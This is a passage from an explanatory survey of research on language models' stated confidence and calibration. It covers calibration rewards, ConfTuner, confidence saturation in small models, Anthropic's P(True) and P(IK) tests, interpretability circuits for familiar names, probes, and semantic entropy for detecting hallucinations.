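| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

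With the correctness reward, the ECE equals the error rate on both sets of tests and the AUROC is 0.50, as they would be for a model that always stated full confidence. The calibration reward almost eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point.

It also more than halved the ECE on the other tests, and did slightly better than a second model of the same size trained only to judge the first one's answers. But an ECE of 0.21 is still poor, as Damani and colleagues say. When they sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

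The results were closer on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, the model given the calibration reward reached 72.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the model given the correctness reward. The separate judge also had an ECE of 0.10, and its AUROC was better than the calibration-reward model's, at 0.78 against 0.67. The team raised that model's AUROC to 0.78 by first training it on 500 discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy outside mathematics then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the extra training made the model lose knowledge it had learned earlier.

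Most of the benefit on HotpotQA came from the calibration reward. Asking the model trained only on correctness to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the discussion, and skipping it shortened the responses by more than half.

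### ConfTuner and confidence in other models' answers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the same scoring rule without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:", and at that point it has a probability for each number from 0 to 100 that it might write next. ConfTuner calculates the Brier score that each number would get and averages these, weighted by the model's probabilities:

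loss = Σ (probability of writing i) × (i/100 − correctness)².

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has a 90% chance of writing "95" and a 10% chance of writing "30". The loss is 0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.82. Training lowers it by moving probability from "95" to "30". Averaged over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. Unlike the method used on GPT-3, this method requires only a mark of right or wrong for each answer, not an estimate of the right confidence.

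ConfTuner needed 2,000 marked answers from HotpotQA and about four minutes of training. Across five tests, it cut the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.28 to 0.11 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67. Ministral 8B improved by similar or larger amounts. Qwen2.5 7B's calibration improved much less, and its ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the source of the training data. Accuracy usually fell a little. Llama's fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps.

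Two of the paper's side experiments suggest that a good part of the signal in Llama's confidence ratings reflects how hard the question is, as with BlenderBot's calibrator. A model can judge that without examining its own answer. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, both slightly better than GPT-4o's ratings of itself. In the other, Llama had to state its confidence before answering, and its AUROC fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

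### Marking doubt during the reasoning

A confidence score at the end of a response can't show which step was doubtful, and it comes after the model has committed to an answer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a special marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. Another program could then search for documents before the model finished.

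The reward had four levels: 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. These are equal when p is about 57%, so the model should use the marker whenever p is lower. A further penalty discouraged it from using the marker more than twice.

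Over six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this could be entirely because the share of responses with a proper final answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. The marker worked better as part of a larger system, in which a small classifier used the model's activations around the marker to determine whether to search. On a development set, this system triggered a search for 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. About 83% of the answers that triggered a search were wrong.

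Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a version that states its confidence as a number at the end, using a reward algebraically identical to the one from MIT. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The number helps someone decide whether to trust a finished answer, while the marker lets a system try to improve the answer before finishing it.

### Numbers stuck near the top of the scale

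Like Gemma 3 4B, several other small models give nearly every answer near-maximum confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven open models on 524 TriviaQA questions after publishing his predictions and analysis plan. He had predicted that at least 60% of their confidence scores would be 95 or higher, and on average 91.7% were. Two models never gave a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but this came from the few answers with lower scores.

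Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With this prompt, five of the seven models got less than 5% of the questions right, compared with at least 59% when they were asked for a number. The prompt asked them to rate "the answer above" but not to give an answer, so many of them probably gave only a rating. He doesn't conclude that verbal scales are useless, and notes that other researchers found a wider spread of stated confidence in the larger Gemma 3 27B.

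When Cacioli tried to train the habit away, the result depended heavily on the choice of examples. He sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state the share that were right as its confidence. His published plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he departed from the plan and put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. Gemma then stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, and its overall accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points.

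Wang and colleagues, who had found the same habit hard to undo with a calibration reward, derive a formula for the problem. The pressure to state a particular number more often is

(how often the model states it) × (its expected reward − the average reward).

If a model states 40% in one response out of a thousand, training pushes it towards 40% only a thousandth as strongly as the difference in reward would suggest, even if 40% is the best number to state. ConfTuner's loss has the same property, since it weights each number by the model's probability of writing it. This may help explain the weak result on Qwen.

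Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's target confidence halfway between the share that were right and that response's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for every target. The model learns from the target confidence in wrong responses but not from their reasoning.

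With this preparation, the MIT reward gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects, compared with 0.14 and 0.31 without it. Accuracy rose by about two points on both. In the same experiments, after training with the reward alone, AUROC averaged 0.82 on the mathematics tests, compared with 0.72 for the original model, although it had not risen during training.

### Whether the number depends on the answer

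A model's stated confidence should change when its answer changes. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that it often doesn't, and that this failure is a primary driver of overconfidence. They propose further training that makes the model take its own answer into account. Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the problem with a model that is 90% confident that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident that he was born in 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility, a readiness to accept a claim because someone has presented it.

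*Same Answer, Different Confidence* measures the effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experimenters inserted an answer of their choice and let the model write only the probability. Right answers got 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same number. Answers taken from unrelated questions got only 18% on average, so the models' confidence seems to have depended on little more than whether an answer was of a plausible kind.

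How an answer was written affected a model's confidence more than whether it was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed, though both were correct. The standard form was usually closer to what the model would have written. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one.

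Presenting an answer as the model's own can also raise the model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) places the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, and models are more confident when the answer is in their own turn. This is a problem for chatbots because the answer that needs checking is nearly always the chatbot's own.

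Studies of models' internals also suggest that stated confidence is only weakly tied to accuracy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces high stated confidence to a small group of components that respond to an answer largely regardless of whether it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models represent their accuracy almost independently of the confidence they state.

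### Rewording the request

A model's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again in two equivalent ways, once as the probability that the answer was right on a scale from 0 to 100, and once as the probability that it was wrong. The confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user accepted only answers rated 80% or above, the rewording would have reversed the decision for 4% to 9% of answers.

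Rewording the request for a confidence level doesn't necessarily remove overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that all the main models tested overstated their confidence on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. All of them remained overconfident when the request was reworded, and the size of the error changed by less than 10 points in four of five models. The models were weak, answering only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly.

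The prompt used to calculate token probability also affects how it compares with stated confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. The token probability of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.57 when calculated after the bare question, and 0.76 when calculated after the prompt that had produced the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* therefore recommends that researchers publish the full prompt they used for each measure.

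Most of this evidence comes from small models, and larger ones can do much better without special training. Meyer and colleagues gave 100 TriviaQA questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The AUROC was 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, far above the results for small models on similar questions. However, these figures are imprecise because Claude made only eight errors and DeepSeek only nine.

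The answer key also caused problems. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that the automatic marking had rejected three right answers from Claude and four from DeepSeek, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". They also dropped one question whose answer is disputed. A confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and there were so few real errors that these corrections substantially improved the models' apparent calibration.

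## Anthropic's tests of whether models know what they know

Lin and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had information about whether its answers were right before anyone trained it to state its confidence. Two months later, in July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a more direct test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They worked mainly with pretrained models, in four sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They recorded the probabilities of particular tokens, or trained an extra output to predict whether the model would answer correctly, rather than having the models write out a percentage.

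### Multiple choice and the format of the question

The team began with multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and BIG Bench, a large set of tasks contributed by many researchers. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model had to reply with only a letter, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, even on a test of logical reasoning that was hard for it. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five worked examples.

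Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's usual format, which lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out the one it chooses. With letters, the model can answer with a single token and doesn't have to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" did more damage, lowering both accuracy and calibration. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, even when given 20 worked examples. A model can pick from a list by comparing the options with each other, but "none of the above" requires it to decide whether each option is right on its own. Checking a chatbot's answer is closer to this second task, because the answer usually comes without alternatives.

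A true-or-false format worked better. The team took the right option and a random wrong one from each question, and asked the model separately whether each was true. The largest model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version of the model trained with RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, as GPT-4 later did, but raising its temperature from 1 to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. If a model gives two options 99% and 1%, this change makes them about 86% and 14%. The team warned that adjusting the temperature might not fix miscalibration caused by heavier RLHF.

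### P(True), or judging a proposed answer

Good calibration on true-or-false questions suggested a way to check open-ended answers. The model first proposes an answer, and then judges whether it is true. Take one of the paper's questions, which asks which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The answer is Idaho. Suppose the model draws five answers at random, and the researchers want to check the first, which is Texas. They give the model this prompt:

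```
Question: What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: Texas
Idaho
Wyoming
Idaho
Colorado
Possible Answer: Texas
Is the possible answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The possible answer is:
```

The next token should be the model's verdict. The researchers record the probability of "(A)", regardless of which letter is most likely. If that probability is 0.3, then P(True) for Texas is 30%. The basic version of the method leaves out the brainstormed ideas and shows only the answer being tested.

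The extra answers give the model something to compare. Here they vary widely, which suggests the model is guessing, and Idaho comes up more often than Texas. This resembles counting how often repeated answers agree, except that the model weighs the answers itself and can take into account that a rarer answer is more plausible.

The team tested P(True) on TriviaQA, arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. Without worked examples, P(True) tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples mainly improved calibration and had little effect on the AUROC. Showing the model five sampled answers helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on school mathematics and programming, where each answer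 is a whole solution.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct substantially more often than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. The ability to check answers therefore improved faster with size than the ability to produce them. P(True) later became a common baseline for other methods, such as semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. This makes sense, because a model's own errors are answers that were plausible enough for it to write.

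### P(IK), or predicting success from the question alone

A model needs an answer to judge before it can estimate P(True). P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that an answer drawn at random from it will be right.

To get this prediction, the team added an extra output to the model, which turns the activations at the last token of the question into a probability. They then drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA training question and marked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". For a prediction p, the training penalty on those 30 copies is

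penalty = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p).

This is smallest when 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 20/30. The model therefore does best by predicting the share of its answers that are right.

For the rodeo question, the prompt is much simpler than before:

```
Question: What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?
Answer:
```

In training, ten other trivia questions with answers preceded each question to show the format. The researchers read the probability, P(IK), from the extra output without having the model write an answer. The largest model gave 18%, which means it should answer about 18 in 100 questions like this correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the training had used only questions without articles.

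When the prompt included a hint for a mathematics problem, P(IK) generally rose as the hint revealed more of a correct solution, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised P(IK), though less than good hints did.

### P(IK) on unfamiliar tasks

The harder test was whether a model trained to predict its success on trivia could also predict its success on other tasks. The table compares the largest model trained on trivia alone with the same model trained on the first four tasks. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems. For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

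| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was better at telling which arithmetic questions it could answer than which trivia questions it could answer. That may not be very impressive, since the arithmetic questions ranged from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, and their length is a good clue to their difficulty. The model's percentages were much less reliable, with a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic to the training cut the score to 0.042.

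The model's predictions of whether it knew the answer were worst on LAMBADA. It gave low probabilities to nearly all of these questions, including the many it could answer, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every question.

Training on a wider range of questions helped on the school mathematics problems, but it turned the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident. So someone using P(IK) on a new kind of question couldn't trust the percentage or tell in advance whether it would be too high or too low.

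### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for most models. To test whether P(IK) also reflects a model's knowledge of its own abilities, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, on the TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
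|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

On questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, each model gave higher probabilities to the ones it could answer itself. General difficulty can't explain this, but the differences are only about six points.

In a second test, the team trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's results as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's results, at 0.846 against 0.872. An outside model could therefore predict a model's successes nearly as well as the model itself. Similarly, BlenderBot's calibrator did just as well from the question alone. The "mostly" in the paper's title seems generous as a claim about knowledge specific to the model, but it fairly describes how well P(True) and P(IK) worked on familiar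 tasks.

P(IK) can also be high on some questions without any knowledge. If someone asks for a composite number (one that isn't prime) between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time. Because pretrained models learn from human writing, these experiments also can't distinguish a model that recognizes what is true from one that recognizes what people usually say.

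### The familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The P(IK) experiments show that further training can get a model to predict whether it will answer correctly, but not whether an ordinary chatbot uses such information when it decides whether to answer. Nearly three years later, Anthropic looked for evidence of such use inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

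Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a small share of text and often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could diagram which features activated or suppressed which others on the way to the reply. They then tested the diagram by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

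Their main example was Michael Batkin, a name that Haiku didn't recognize. When Haiku had only to continue a sentence about the sport he plays, without the format of a chat, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and replied that it couldn't find a definite record of him. Something in post-training had taught it to hold back, and the tracing suggests how this works:

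1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, it also activates "known answer" features. These suppress the other two groups, and Haiku answers.

Nothing about Batkin triggers the third step, so the model apologizes despite a competing group of features that promote the name of a sport.

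The circuit goes wrong when Haiku recognizes a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's own authors and less well known, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, and Batson's had activated none of them. The team then changed the features directly:

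| Question | Change to the model | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" up | Haiku names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" down | Haiku sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" up | Haiku still doesn't refuse |
| Paper by Batson | "Known answer" up | Haiku makes up an answer |
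| Paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" down | Haiku eventually declines |

Four of these results fit the proposed circuit, but the third doesn't, because a strong signal that the name is unfamiliar should have made the model refuse.

The Karpathy error may help explain why models invent references, which the theory based on facts seen only once accounts for poorly. A circuit that responds to the author's name would explain why a model tries to answer. It would also fit Yin's finding that invented references disproportionately credit prominent scholars, whose names a model is most likely to recognize.

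### The same signal in Gemma and Llama

Four months earlier, a separate team had found something similar in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Do I Know This Entity?*). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. The team then looked for features that were active at the end of the name for known items but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

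The best ones worked for all four kinds of item. One responded to "Michael Jordan", and its counterpart responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

To test whether these features affected refusals, the team asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma model 100 questions about unknown items. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's influence made it refuse much less often. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

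The team found the features in the pretrained version of Gemma, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. So pretraining seems to produce a signal for familiar names, which post-training then connects to refusals. This fits what Chen and colleagues found in their Classical Chinese model, which had no post-training. As that model trained, its probabilities separated real from invented history increasingly clearly, but it became no more likely to express doubt about the invented events.

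A model's familiarity with a name is a crude guide to whether it knows a particular fact, and a better signal may be available. Text about real people doing invented things was even less predictable to the Chinese model than text about wholly invented events. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is, was 4.2 times as high for the first kind as for real history, and 2.4 times as high for the second. Some of the invented deeds were outlandish, such as a poet presenting the art of flying to the court, which probably increased the difference. Still, a refusal mechanism that used this kind of signal might have caught the Karpathy error, where the name was familiar but the claim about him was false.

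### What tracing a circuit can establish

Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. They also acknowledge that the diagrams describe the substitute network, which matches Claude imperfectly, and that the method doesn't explain why the model attends to some words rather than others. The team often had to push features far above their normal activity to get clear effects, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. The Gemma experiments also used strong interventions.

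Tracing circuits is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Nobody has therefore traced enough errors to estimate what share of a chatbot's false statements come from familiar names. The study is good evidence that some errors arise this way, but Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects real awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on who the question is about.

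### Where the model computes its stated confidence

When a chatbot writes "80%" after an answer, it might work the number out on request, or it might use an assessment it made while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and instructions to rate the answer, ending in a colon. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the later request for a rating.

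In the clearest experiment, the team took the model's activations at the line break in a question it had rated with low confidence and inserted them at the same point in a question it had rated with high confidence. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The same swap at the next token had no such effect. The team also swapped activations between two high-confidence questions to control for the disturbance caused by the swap itself.

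Another experiment stopped the final colon from drawing on earlier parts of the text. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has finished writing it, store the result at the line break, and retrieve it when someone asks for a rating. Most of these effects were partial, so this is probably the main route but not the only one. The team found similar storage in Qwen 2.5 7B and, less cleanly, in a reasoning model.

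The stored assessment contained information beyond the token probabilities. The activations at the line break explained 38.0% of the variation in the ratings, while several measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10.0%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer. However, the ratings were no more accurate than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

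### What the rest of the rating contains

A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that much of the extra content has little to do with whether the answer is right. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a later, separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

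He tested four models without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o, on two sets of questions. For every model on both question sets, the models' ratings of themselves in words predicted this later choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. After a correction for calibration, token probabilities mostly predicted the later choice and correctness about equally well. They also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings in words did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. In four reasoning models, the ratings also predicted the later choice better than correctness.

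Part of this has a less interesting explanation. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold, its ratings will predict its choices well even if they are only noisy estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but barely predicted whether it was right. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

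"Readiness" may be too strong a word, because random variation that affected both the rating and the later choice could produce a similar pattern. Either way, what the rating adds to the token probabilities gives a user almost no information about the truth.

### Two directions inside the model

If stated confidence and accuracy are largely separate, researchers should be able to see the separation in a model's activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar looked for it in three small models. They trained two linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's activations. One estimated how often the model would answer a question correctly, and the other estimated the confidence it would state.

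Both probes worked, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same, 0 if they were at right angles and −1 if they were opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the model examined most closely. In Kumaran's study, the directions for abstaining and for being right were also roughly at right angles in two Gemma models.

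The relationship between the two directions changed with the prompt. With a second way of measuring them, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its chances of solving the problem. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the directions largely opposed each other. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning, but they took these activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating first. Something about the combined request may be responsible instead.

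They also used the two directions to correct the ratings. Their method reads the accuracy estimate for each question, then pushes the activations along the confidence direction far enough that the stated number should match the estimate. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. But the estimate comes from the question alone, as P(IK) does, so the method can flag hard problems but assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same problem.

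Reading the activations after the model has answered avoids this limitation. In Cacioli's tests, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence was little better than giving the same percentage every time, but a linear probe reading a middle layer at the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.837. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar contrast in longer calculations, where probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the output looked plausible.

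A successful probe shows that a developer can extract the information, which is useful, but not that the model uses it. At several places in the prompt, Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and confidence from the activations, but changing those activations had no effect on the rating.

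## Semantic entropy, or measuring uncertainty from repeated answers

Probes need access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots rarely have. But anyone can ask a chatbot the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turned this idea into a score called semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers to one question vary in meaning.

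### Grouping answers by meaning

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia ten times and gets ten differently worded replies. Six mean Canberra ("It's Canberra", "Canberra is the capital"), three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. A program that compared only the wordings would find no agreement. The Oxford method first groups the replies by meaning. Two replies go in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A small language model trained to recognize entailment checks this. It processes each reply together with the question, because the word "Canberra" alone doesn't state anything.

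The method then computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

In the simplest version, P(group) is the share of replies in the group. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 this gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Treating all ten wordings as different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible score for ten replies. If all ten meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero. The standard version calculates P(group) from the token probabilities of the replies. Counting the replies instead works with any chatbot and did about as well in later tests.

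Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open pretrained model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, ten answers contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. The sizes of the groups mattered more on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Counting gave 0.66 there, and entropy gave 0.77.

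### The experiments in *Nature*

A larger test followed in June 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*). It used six open chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five sets covering trivia, Wikipedia articles, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. Some sets include a passage containing the answer, but the team withheld the passages because the models made too few errors with them.

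For each question, the team sampled ten answers to compute the entropy. It sampled one more at a low temperature as the model's best answer, which GPT-4 marked against the reference answer. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

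The grouping sometimes went wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year alone doesn't entail the full date, so the method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with the random choices made in sampling. They call these errors confabulations, a word Kim and colleagues later used in nearly the opposite sense. The AUROC of 0.790 covers every kind of error, including those that semantic entropy can't detect, so it probably understates how well the method detects arbitrary ones.

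The ranking of the methods may not hold for newer models. P(True) improved with model size in the *Nature* experiments, and the team noted that it might become more competitive. Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and found that agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.79 for Claude and 0.77 for DeepSeek, well below the AUROC of the models' stated confidence. But three further answers allow only four possible scores, and using ten might have improved the result.

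### Checking a long answer

A biography contains many claims, and two accurate biographies of the same person can mention different ones. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) therefore scored each sentence separately. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. They used ChatGPT to check whether each of these versions supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the share of versions that did not support it.

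Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences, so a method that flagged sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Manakul and colleagues found that, averaged over all possible thresholds, 93% of the sentences SelfCheckGPT flagged contained errors, compared with 88% for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities. For whole passages, the SelfCheckGPT score had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.58 for token probabilities. Checking the sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so comparing them with GPT-3's own text gave much of the benefit of checking a reference work.

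One weakness is that a true sentence looks unsupported if the other versions happen to leave that fact out. Farquhar's team avoided this by asking about each claim directly. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each one three more times, and the team averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. This method detected false claims better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But if a system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) did slightly better on the rest. Writing suitable questions was the main source of mistakes.

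### From entropy to a probability or a threshold

Semantic entropy only ranks questions from less to more doubtful, so an entropy of 0.90 doesn't correspond to any particular chance that an answer is right. Entropy describes the whole set of replies, so Canberra and Melbourne get the same score in the example. Kuhn and colleagues didn't report a Brier score because it would require the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer.

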